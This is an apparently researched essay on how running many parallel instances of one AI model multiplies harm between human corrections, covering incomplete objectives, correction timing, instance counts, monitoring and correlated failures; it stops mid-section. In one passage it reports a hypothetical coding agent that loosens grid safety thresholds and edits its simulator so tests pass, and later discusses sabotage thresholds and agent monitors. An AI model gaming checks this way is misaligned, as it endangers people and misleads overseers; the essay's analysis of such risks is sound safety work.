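# How the number of AI instances multiplies harm between human corrections

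## Incomplete objectives, human corrections and parallel instances

The goal or reward that developers give an AI system is usually an *incomplete objective*, meaning that it leaves out some of what people care about. People who deploy a system with such an objective rely on watching what it does, noticing what goes wrong and changing it, but the system keeps acting in the meantime. Companies now run very many copies of one model at once, and every copy can act between the start of a harmful behaviour and its correction, while people can process reports of harm only as fast as they can read them. This is the basis for the argument that the number of copies multiplies the harm done before each correction. The two main replies are that large scale also produces more reports, which may reveal a problem sooner, and that a developer can release a model to a small share of users first, so that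 a fault reaches few people before someone finds it.

### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of incomplete objectives. A human cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The human cannot act on the world directly and has to work through a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, because listing everything that matters is impractical. The robot then changes the world bit by bit to raise its objective, which does not depend on the attributes the human left out.

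Their worked example is a feed that recommends content. The designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is their sum, and the users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen set a shared limit:

U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each additional point uses more of the 100 units than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers in the example include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

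The feed starts chronological or random, with high diversity and well-being. The numbers below assume that the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, that none can fall below zero, and that the robot treats its two attributes equally.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Objective (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gain used up | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
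| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, revenue and engagement are scarce while diversity and well-being are plentiful, so the robot raises the total by shifting attention from the second pair to the first. After the peak, the same shift lowers the total. The stated objective rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that number would see steady progress from the first row to the last. The later rows are a case of *exploitation*, meaning behaviour, intended or not, that scores well on the stated objective by sacrificing what that objective leaves out.

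Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, true utility eventually falls arbitrarily low whichever attributes the designer picks and whatever optimization method the robot uses. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each attribute yields less and less benefit for the resources it takes. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall very far. If the omitted attribute has a high floor, as in the table, the loss stops once the attribute reaches that floor.

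### Changing the objective at intervals

The paper's remedy is to stop treating the objective as final. At fixed intervals of length δ (delta), the human reviews everything that has happened so far and either switches the robot off, leaves its objective alone, or gives it a new one. Unless it is switched off, the robot then optimizes its current objective until the next check.

This does not help against every possible robot. A sufficiently bad one could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a little ad revenue, and could do so in an arbitrarily short time. A human who wants the best worst-case result must therefore switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3).

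The paper calls this result unsatisfying and adds the assumption that the robot is *efficient*. An efficient robot still takes resources from diversity and well-being, but only to put them into revenue or engagement. Whether the robot helps then depends on which attributes are in the objective. The paper defines an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained by spending a little more of the limited resource on it. In the feed example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value, so at the start it is 0.5 for ad revenue and about 0.07 for diversity. Theorem 3 says that if the objective contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then within some neighbourhood of the current state every efficient move that raises the objective also raises true utility. The feed's designers therefore began with the right pair, revenue and engagement. At the peak all four sensitivities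 are equal, and beyond it diversity and well-being have the highest sensitivities and should be in the objective instead.

Proposition 4 turns this into a rule about timing. Suppose the robot never changes the world faster than some speed ε (epsilon). Between two checks the state can then travel no further than ε × δ. If every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood of Theorem 3, true utility is certain to improve over the interval, and the human can look again, choose a new objective and repeat. Write r for the distance that is safe in every direction, and the condition becomes

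ε × δ ≤ r

If r is 6 units and the state moves 2 units a day, a check every three days is enough. If it moves 4 units a day, the human has to check every day and a half. Many instances acting on the same state make it move faster, so the human who sets δ must check more often or lose the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The robot must be efficient, and its speed must be bounded. The human must see the state of the world at each check, know which attributes matter most in that state, and remain able to intervene, so the robot must not obstruct a change of objective. The assumption about what the human knows is in some tension with the example, in which designers left well-being out because they could hardly measure it. The remedy works only if those designers can tell when well-being has become scarcer than revenue. Even when every assumption holds, Proposition 4 guarantees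 improvement but not any particular amount.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The decline then disappears, and combining this restraint with regular updates leads to the best state available. They concede that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard for any system, so in practice preventing the decline depends mostly on the updates.

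In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Once someone has identified a failure like this, the designer can usually patch the reward to rule it out, but they argue that there are far too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove their main result for an idealized agent that knows its environment and optimizes a fixed objective perfectly, and they name limits on capability as one way to avoid the danger. Their point about patches doesn't depend on those idealized assumptions. If designers can repair an objective only after a failure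 has occurred, some harm comes before every repair, so it matters how long the repair takes to arrive.

### Corrections and the revision interval

A *correction* is a human change that stops or alters a behaviour. In the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, it takes effect as soon as the human decides on it. A deployed language model can be corrected in several ways, which require very different amounts of work before they take effect.

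The lightest correction is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. It needs no training. New conversations follow the edited prompt as soon as the servers load it, though an agent in the middle of a long task may carry on under the old instructions until it restarts. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version, which helps only if that version is still available and does not have the same fault. Retraining is slower because engineers have to collect examples of the behaviour, run the training and test the result before release. Changing the training objective is the slowest correction, since someone must first work out what the objective left out and then do everything that retraining requires. A developer can also shut the service down, which is quick but disrupts everyone who depends on it.

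Of these, only the changed training objective corresponds to the update in the model, and the shutdown corresponds to the model's off switch. An edited prompt may stop a behaviour within the day, but the incomplete objective that produced it remains and could produce similar behaviour when circumstances change.

Published times for corrections are hard to find, but Anthropic has released figures on how it supervises its internal agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or some 21,000 actions. A block stops a single action but is not yet a correction, because the next agent in the same position may try the same thing. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags roughly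 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go on to humans. These weekly counts don't give the time to a correction, but they show how little of the record people read.

The *revision interval*, T, is the time from the start of a harmful behaviour to the correction that ends it. It is the sum of the *detection time*, from the first harmful action until the people responsible recognise a problem, and the *response lag*, L, from that recognition until the correction has reached every instance. (L no longer stands for the number of attributes.) For example, if a chatbot begins giving dangerous advice at noon on Monday, the developer's staff recognise the problem at noon on Wednesday, and a fix reaches the last server at noon on Thursday, the detection time is two days, the response lag is one day and T is three days.

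In practice, T can be longer than δ, the time between checks. In the model, the human sees everything at each check and the new objective applies immediately, so a harm that starts between two checks lasts at most δ. A developer who reviews a product every morning has a δ of one day, but T may still be several weeks if the developer misses the harm in the review or if the repair takes a new round of training.

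### Users, actions and instances

An *instance* is one running copy of a model working on one conversation or task. Many instances can share the same hardware. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the nonprofit Epoch AI, modelled how a rack of 72 Nvidia chips would serve Kimi K2.6, a large open model. In this theoretical calculation, the rack's total output rises until about 870 users share it, so one stored set of the model's parameters would support about 870 instances.

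People discussing the scale of AI tend to confuse three numbers: the number of users; the *action volume*, n, which is the number of actions or responses that all instances produce in a day; and N, the number of instances running at once. A person who asks a chatbot one question on a Tuesday counts as a weekly user, adds one to Tuesday's action volume, and uses one instance for a few seconds.

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects n and N. The average number of things in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each takes. With n counted per day and the duration W in seconds, and 86,400 seconds in a day,

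N = (n ÷ 86,400) × W

If a hypothetical service gives 3 billion responses a day and spends 10 seconds on each, about 34,700 requests arrive every second. Each request runs for 10 seconds, so an average of about 347,000 instances run at once. The number is higher when traffic peaks.

Duration matters as much as volume. According to a passage from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, quoted on Ftrain, only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs longer than about 42 minutes, and the median is much shorter. But a single 42-minute turn adds as much to N as 252 ten-second answers, while its share of the action volume depends on how many steps the agent takes.

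User counts are the easiest figures to find but the least informative about the number of instances. OpenAI announced at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At the assumed 347,000 instances, that would be about one instance for every 3,500 weekly users. User counts also differ in what they cover. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that the billion OpenAI celebrated that summer covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, whereas ПРАЙМ gives a summer figure of one billion for ChatGPT's weekly users alone.

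Usage can also grow much faster than the number of users. For its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. The following year, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported more than 900 million users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute. The number of users had grown by about an eighth, while API traffic had grown by a factor of two and a half. Always-on agents further weaken the link between the number of users and usage. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes personal agents called dots, which watch a user's email and calendar and act without a prompt. Each has its own cloud computer for tasks on the web. If 1% of OpenAI's 100 million paying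 users had a dot working at a given moment, those agents alone would make up a million instances.

### How many instances run at once

The most reliable figure for N comes from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If the billion decisions screened that month came from the same agents, they made about 32 million a day, or one per agent roughly every 80 seconds. However, this figure covers only one company's internal use, which is small compared with the use of a public chatbot.

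For public products, the number of instances has to be estimated from computing power or tokens. Epoch AI assumes that a user expects at least 35 tokens of output per second, so dividing the total output rate by 35 gives the approximate number of instances writing at the same moment. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms. Epoch AI assumes that models read eight tokens for each one they write, which gives about 130 million tokens written per second, or 3.7 million instances. Under the same assumptions, the 15 billion tokens a minute on OpenAI's API correspond to about 800,000 instances. These estimates rely on rough figures and leave out the time a model spends reading its input, and they are too high if the real systems write faster than 35 tokens a second.

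| What the count covers | Basis | Instances at once |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main internal platform | Company count, August 2026 (CNA) | about 30,000 |
| A chat service with 3 billion responses a day | Assumed 10 seconds each | about 347,000 |
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI's token figure, Epoch AI's assumptions | about 800,000 |
| All Google platforms | Epoch AI's estimate of tokens written | about 3.7 million |
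| All recent Nvidia chips in the world | Epoch AI's estimate of capacity, late 2025 | 14 to 570 million |

The last row is an upper limit for all companies combined on one generation of hardware, which makes up about 40% of the world's AI computing supply. The range is wide because requests vary in length, and an agent with a long history needs far more memory and computation than a chatbot answering a short question.

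Claims about millions of AI instances often rest on a well-known estimate of a different quantity. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, calculated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day, which they estimated at about 19 trillion, by the number a person gets through in a working day, or the number a model needs to finish a day's worth of a person's tasks. The result measures human-equivalent labour on tasks that AI can already do. It would be the same if half as many instances each worked twice as fast, so it cannot be used as N.

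For that calculation, the authors assume about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day in September 2025, averaging 4,000 tokens each. If each message takes 10 seconds, Little's law gives about 460,000 instances. If the model has to write all 4,000 tokens at 35 a second, each message takes nearly two minutes and the result is 5.3 million. The two results differ only because of the assumed response time, which is the input outsiders know least about.

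Some of the larger claims are forecasts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power, each thinking at 50 times human speed. This projection depends on large efficiency gains that have not yet happened, and it is not evidence about the present.

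A single large company can fairly be said to run "millions of copies" if that means conversations and tasks in progress across all its products. The estimates would have to be much too high for Google's true total to be below a million. The evidence is weaker for a single model, which matters because instances of the same model are the most likely to share an error. Google's total covers many products and presumably more than one model, and The Korea Times reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions at once, the cheapest at a fifth of the price of the best. It seems safe to say that one widely used model has hundreds of thousands of instances running at once, and a few million is plausible.

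## How harm in one revision interval grows with the number of instances

The argument that running many instances at once multiplies the harm done before each correction has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The objective is incomplete.
2. Each instance does some harm per day through what the objective leaves out, and it does about as much when many others are running as when few are.
3. The instances act at the same time.
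4. The revision interval does not shrink in proportion to the number of instances.
5. Therefore, the harm done within one revision interval rises with the number of instances.

Some people dispute premise 4 because they expect a large user base to expose faults sooner. A staged rollout weakens premise 3, because few instances of a new version act at once until early users have tried it. Premise 2 fails when the supply of things to exploit is limited, because later instances find less left to take. People who object that benefits also grow with scale accept the conclusion but deny that it is a reason for concern.

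Marklund and colleagues note that developers often freeze a model's parameters before release, so the deployed model is not explicitly optimizing any objective. It is an open question when such a model still behaves as if it were. Premise 2 doesn't depend on the answer, because if training on an incomplete objective has left a model with habits that harm people, every instance repeats those habits.

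### The arithmetic of one interval

The expected harm in one revision interval, H, is the product of four quantities:

H = n × p × h × T

Here n is the action volume per day, p is the *failure rate* (the share of actions that do harm), h is the average harm per failure, and T is the revision interval in days. If every instance works at the same pace, n rises in proportion to the number of instances, N.

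The hypothetical chat service produces 3 billion responses a day from about 347,000 instances. This example assumes that one response in a million is harmful, that each harmful response does $20 of harm on average, and that a correction takes three days, two for detection and one for the response lag. The service then produces 3,000 harmful responses a day and 9,000 in the interval, so H is $180,000, or about 52 cents per instance.

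With twice as many instances, H doubles to $360,000 unless T halves to a day and a half. If the response lag stays at one day, detection must be four times as fast, taking half a day instead of two. With three times as many instances, T would have to fall to one day. The response lag alone takes that long, so detection would have to be instant. Premise 4 can therefore still hold after a large improvement in detection, provided that the response lag does not shrink as well.

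Published values for p vary widely with the conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found what it calls collateral failures in 1.5% of runs without added hazards. When the testers combined several hazards, such as injected instructions and software faults, the share rose to 20%. These are shares of whole runs, so n must count runs if either figure is used as p. Some failures also do no harm. In the tests with software faults, only 41.3% of the runs in which an agent mishandled a fault produced a duplicate effect, partly because an app may refuse a repeated request.

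*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed reported incidents in 108 replications and ran five current models through them. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions, against 0% to 1% of matched control sessions. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every incident in the set had already gone wrong once. In the repeated runs, every replication had the same outcome as before, whether harmful or harmless. This suggests that p is an average over a few situations in which a model fails regularly and many in which it hardly ever does. If so, a service's failure rate can jump when its users bring it a new kind of task.

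### Many instances acting on one state

The formula adds up separate harms, but instances can also change the same thing together. Under Proposition 4, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's timing rule, a single robot with a top speed of ε and a safe distance of r may run for δ = r ÷ ε before the next check. Their paper does not extend this rule to N instances, but doing so only requires adding up the changes the instances make.

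If all N instances push the state in the same direction, their combined speed is up to N × ε, so the safe interval falls to δ ÷ N. If each instance pushes in its own random direction, most of the pushes cancel out. The average squared speed is then N × ε², which gives a typical speed of √N × ε and a safe interval of about δ ÷ √N. The table assumes a safe radius of 10 units and a speed of 0.01 units an hour for each instance.

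| Instances | Combined speed (units an hour) | Safe interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000, all in the same direction | 10 | 1 hour |
| 1,000, in random directions | about 0.32 | about 32 hours |
| 1,000, in random directions apart from a 10% shared push | about 1.05 | about 9.5 hours |

The interval for random directions is only typical, because a thousand random pushes could happen to point the same way. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement, and for a thousand instances that guarantee holds only with the one-hour interval. The calculation also assumes that each instance keeps its direction until the check. If each picked a new direction every hour, the state would wander and typically take about 1,000 hours to travel 10 units.

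The last row matters most for large services. The shared part of the push grows in proportion to N, while the random part grows only with √N. The shared part therefore outweighs the random part once it makes up more than 1 ÷ √N of each instance's push, which is about 3% for a thousand instances and less than 0.2% for 347,000. At that scale, a slight shared bias is enough to make the safe interval shrink nearly in proportion to N. Instances of one model are likely to have some shared bias because they share the model's faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such faults can spread to every application that depends on the model.

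In a simulated market, however, identical copies did not always raise prices together. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested pairs of pricing algorithms against each other for 250,000 rounds. Prices settled clearly above the competitive level only when both sellers used the same UCB algorithm, a type that scores options more generously the less it has tried them. Pairs of different algorithms nearly always priced competitively, as did identical pairs of every other algorithm. Copies of one system may therefore be more likely than a mixed group to push in the same direction, but this depends on the system.

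The extension also assumes that the instances are efficient as a group, because Proposition 4 covers only efficient robots and several individually efficient instances can be inefficient together. For example, two instances writing headlines for rival newspapers might each give up some accuracy to attract readers. If they only take readers from each other, accuracy falls and total readership doesn't rise. The guarantee of improvement then no longer applies, however often the human checks.

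### Shared and separate states

The safe interval shrinks only when the instances act on a *shared state*, such as a market, a public debate or a code library that many programs use. Most work for individual users concerns *separate states*. If a thousand instances each work on a different person's tax return, a mistake in one return does not change the others. The harms add up as in the formula, but no single return moves any further from what its owner wants, so a check at the old interval δ is still frequent enough for each. However, someone now has to inspect a thousand states at every check, whereas the human in the model sees everything.

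Some work belongs to both groups. If an assistant tells a hundred thousand savers to sell the same shares, each portfolio is a separate state, but the share price is a shared one. Evaluating one saver at a time would capture the loss in each portfolio but could miss the fall in the share price, which also harms people who never used the assistant.

### Slower, proportional and faster growth

The formula makes harm proportional to the number of instances because it holds p and h fixed. In practice, both can change as more instances start work. The table compares three hypothetical cases over one day. In the first, resale agents each try to buy four of a concert's 500 tickets. In the second, each agent files ten tax returns and gets 1% of them wrong on average. In the third, each coding agent sends three proposed changes to a code library whose volunteers can review 400 a day.

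| Instances | Tickets that fans lose | Wrong tax returns | Changes left without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 500 | 20 | 200 |
| 400 | 500 | 40 | 800 |

Ticket losses grow more slowly than the number of agents because the agents compete for a limited supply. Such competition limits harm only if the harm comes from what the agents obtain. If their attempts to buy also crash the ticket website, that damage can keep growing long after the tickets sell out. The number of instances is also a poor guide to their combined ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that parallel instances can do more work, but their outputs may not be independent and their coordination may be unreliable.

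The number of wrong tax returns grows in proportion to the number of agents, since each return is separate and no agent's errors affect another's. The backlog at the code library grows faster because the volunteers have enough spare time to review every change from up to 133 agents. Every change beyond that goes unreviewed, so doubling the number of agents from 200 to 400 quadruples the backlog.

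Harm also grows faster than the number of instances when it appears only above a certain number, and German petrol stations may be a real example. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) quotes a finding by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu that in markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. A review of the field, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), puts the increase at about 28% when both adopted them and zero when only one did, but describes it as a rise in prices. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used algorithms, the effect was significant in only one type of statistical analysis, and it is unclear whether the stations used the same software.

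Laboratory evidence points the other way. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants decide whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm. Many did at first, but fewer did over time, and prices in the algorithmic groups fell in later games. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithms supported collusion. Participants who drop an unprofitable algorithm are in effect correcting it themselves, which may keep a market below the threshold. They would have less reason to drop one that raised their profits at their customers' expense, and the paper suggests that its result may be a lower bound.

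Repetition can also raise h, the harm of each failure. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that accumulated harm depends on more than the number of small failures. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and details that a person shares for separate tasks can reveal more when someone combines them. The paper proposes mechanisms to investigate but does not measure the size of their effects.

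Irreversible loss is the hardest case because correcting the behaviour cannot undo the loss. If the library's volunteers quit under the load, stopping the coding agents does not bring the volunteers back, and faults they would have caught now reach every program that uses the library. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This is only a hypothesis, and the petrol station example is not evidence for anything on that scale.

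### When correction after the fact is enough

In *low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described when people can safely correct a system after it has made mistakes. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers retrain it on the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

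The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is the most that any one decision can change total utility, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. The second is the latency, the number of decisions that the system makes before retraining on a given decision takes effect. Christiano writes it as k, but m is used here. Then ρ × m is the total damage that the system can do before retraining. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a fixed multiple of

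ρ × m × √(number of decisions)

The limit on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the loss, and the average loss per decision falls over time. Christiano calls the situation low-stakes because this limit is meaningful only when ρ × m is small compared with the total value at stake.

He counts latency in decisions rather than days, so it grows with the number of instances. If retraining takes effect after T days, m equals n × T. Suppose each response from the chat service can do at most one cent of damage. In three days, a single instance can do at most $259 of damage, while the whole service can do $90 million, which is 347,000 times as much, even though each response is no more dangerous. These figures are far above H because they assume that every response is as bad as possible.

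Whether the service is still low-stakes depends on what the $90 million is compared with. If each user has a separate state, the total value at stake grows with the number of users, so the harm stays the same proportion of it. A shared state such as an electricity grid is worth about the same however many instances act on it, so adding instances can turn a low-stakes situation into a high-stakes one.

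*Low vs high stakes alignment*, an informal note on Christiano's idea, describes a harder case, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions that are each harmless alone. If one instance meets one precondition a day and developers retrain it after a month, only about 30 have been met by the time they step in. A hundred instances can meet all 100 in a day. The note leaves open whether this case counts as low-stakes. Under Christiano's formal definition it does not, because once 99 preconditions are in place, the next action can cause the whole catastrophe, so ρ is large. Testing single actions in today's world would underestimate ρ.

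*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a test that a developer could apply. In its scenario, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Z is the smallest number of bad actions needed to sabotage the research. The developer uses the error rate, the retraining latency and the number of actions to estimate how many bad actions to expect, and argues that the agent is unlikely to reach Z.

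As an illustration, an agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run, with an error rate of one in 10,000, makes one bad action on average. If sabotage requires five bad actions (Z = 5) and errors are independent, the chance of reaching Z in one run is about 0.4%. If ten such runs can contribute to the same sabotage, the average rises to ten bad actions and the chance of reaching Z to about 97%. Ten times as many runs make sabotage more than 250 times as likely. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the runs to be isolated from each other, which is in effect the purpose of the resets, and they concede that the argument fails if errors can accumulate across runs.

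Christiano's limit also assumes that developers retrain the system on a perfect objective. For training that leaves a fixed rate of error, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρ times that rate times the number of decisions. Because this term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, the average loss no longer falls towards zero. If an objective omits users' well-being and nobody measures it, retraining can go on indefinitely without correcting the harm. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

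### The objection from benefits

The number of useful actions also grows with the number of instances. If each response from the chat service is worth one cent to its recipient, the service produces $90 million of benefit and $180,000 of harm in three days, a ratio of 500 to 1. The ratio depends only on p, h and the benefit of each action. Since n and T cancel out, the ratio is the same for one instance as for a million, so if one instance is worth running, the others are too.

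The objection is enough to decide whether to run more instances if three conditions hold: harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of instances, money or a later repair can make up for the harm, and the same people receive the harm and the benefit. A translation app whose users accept an occasional clumsy sentence meets these conditions. Even then, the ratio of harm to benefit does not determine how much to spend on faster corrections. In the chat example, cutting one day from T prevents $60,000 of harm with 347,000 instances and $600,000 with ten times as many. Spending $100,000 to cut that day is worthwhile only in the second case.

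For shared states, the ratio can change with the number of instances. True utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model counts both benefits and harms. In their feed example, with the starting values used earlier, utility rises from 16 to its peak of 20 as the state moves about 6.4 units. Suppose a group of instances moves the state exactly this far between two checks. Twice as many instances, all pushing the same way, move it about 12.9 units and bring utility back to 16, which erases the gain. Three times as many move it to the end of the path, where utility is 14.1, lower than if people had never run the system.

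Distribution can matter even when the ratio is constant. The 9,000 people who receive a harmful response may get little of the $90 million. If the number of instances grows because more people use the service, more people are harmed but each person's risk stays the same. If the same people use it more, each person's risk rises. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An average would hide the group that was doing worse. Li and colleagues also caution that subgroup analyses can be unreliable unless the study is well designed, so a suspected difference between groups needs a proper test.

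Total harm matters where the capacity to deal with it is fixed. A hospital that can treat ten poisoned patients a day still can't treat a hundred, even if ten times as many people elsewhere received good advice. When harm is irreversible, a comparison of benefit and harm has to cover more than one interval, because the loss continues after the correction. If an error destroys the only copy of an archive that would have been worth $1 million a year, three days of benefit have to be weighed against the loss of $1 million in every later year.

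## Why instances of one model fail together

The formula H = n × p × h × T gives the average harm in one revision interval. That average is the same whether a service's failures arrive at a steady rate or mostly in one week. Instances of one model tend to fail together, because whatever makes one fail is often present in the others. A *correlated failure* is one that many instances share because they run the same model or react to the same conditions.

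### What the instances have in common

Every instance of a model runs the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so all instances have the same tendencies. Instances of one product also start from the same system prompt, and those doing the same job usually call the same tools and search the same sources. Their responses differ because they receive different inputs, have different conversation histories, and normally draw each word at random from a set of likely ones.

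Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers a software team in which one family of models writes the code, defends it and tests it. These roles may share training data, the lineage of the weights, the training procedure, and the tools and prompts. Models from two vendors can share much of their training data but none of the rest, while two instances in one product share all four. Ghanem argues that a model tends to overlook the same flaws in review that it tends to write. For example, if the model writes a flaw in 10% of tasks and an independent checker misses 20% of flaws, 2% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If a checker running the same model misses 60% of the flaws that the model writes, 6% of tasks do. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

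A large human workforce is more varied than many instances of one model. When a tax rule changes, a thousand accountants read different commentaries and bring different training to it. Some of those who get it wrong claim too much and others too little, so their errors partly cancel out. If a model misreads the rule, most of its instances are likely to misread it in the same direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that mistakes shared across a few systems can replace the scattered mistakes of many people, and cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models.

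Human errors don't cancel completely, however, because people with similar training find the same parts of a problem hard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

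### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as neighboring fields might all grow the same crop. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who proved in 2021 that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than the alternatives for each user on their own. Also in 2021, Bommasani and colleagues named homogenization as a risk of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Their later work found that products built on shared models produce similar outcomes.

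When several employers share a hiring algorithm, it can make fewer errors than their separate decisions would and still leave more qualified people without any offer. Suppose three employers each assess the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If each employer independently wrongly rejects 10% of them, there are 300 wrong rejections, but only one applicant is likely to be rejected by all three. If all three use one algorithm that wrongly rejects 8%, there are only 240 wrong rejections, but they fall on the same 80 people, who get no offer.

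### The share that fails at once

The same reasoning applies to failures over time. Suppose each of N instances has a chance p of failing in a given period. If we count a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of one instance's outcome is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two instances' outcomes, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. This is a different ρ from the one in Christiano's limit.

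The variance of the total number of failures has two parts. The N instances contribute p(1 − p) each, and the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρp(1 − p) each. Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the *share* of instances that fail:

Variance = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N]

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the variance levels off at ρp(1 − p). The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for p = 1%.

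| Instances | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

With a million independent instances, the share that fails averages 1% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, so the number of failures almost always stays within a few hundred of 10,000. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, three times the average. Because the share can't fall below zero, this much variation requires many periods with few failures and a few periods with very many. For example, there could be no failures in ten periods out of eleven and 110,000 in the eleventh. At ρ = 1, all million instances fail together in one period out of a hundred.

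In each of these cases the average is 10,000 failures per period. Correlation does not change expected harm if each failure does the same harm, but it makes very bad periods more likely. That matters when people can repair only so much damage at a time. If a company's staff can reverse 20,000 failures per period before the damage becomes permanent, they can keep up with a million independent instances indefinitely. In the correlated pattern, they are idle for ten periods and then leave 90,000 failures unrepaired in the eleventh. Expected harm then rises, because h is larger for a failure that comes with 100,000 others.

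### How closely copies of one model agree

Estimating ρ requires repeated runs of one model. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents questions that required reasoning, searching and tool use, usually running each one 64 times. They calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than chance differences between runs. When results are either right or wrong, this is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen question, so it estimates ρ when every instance faces the same task.

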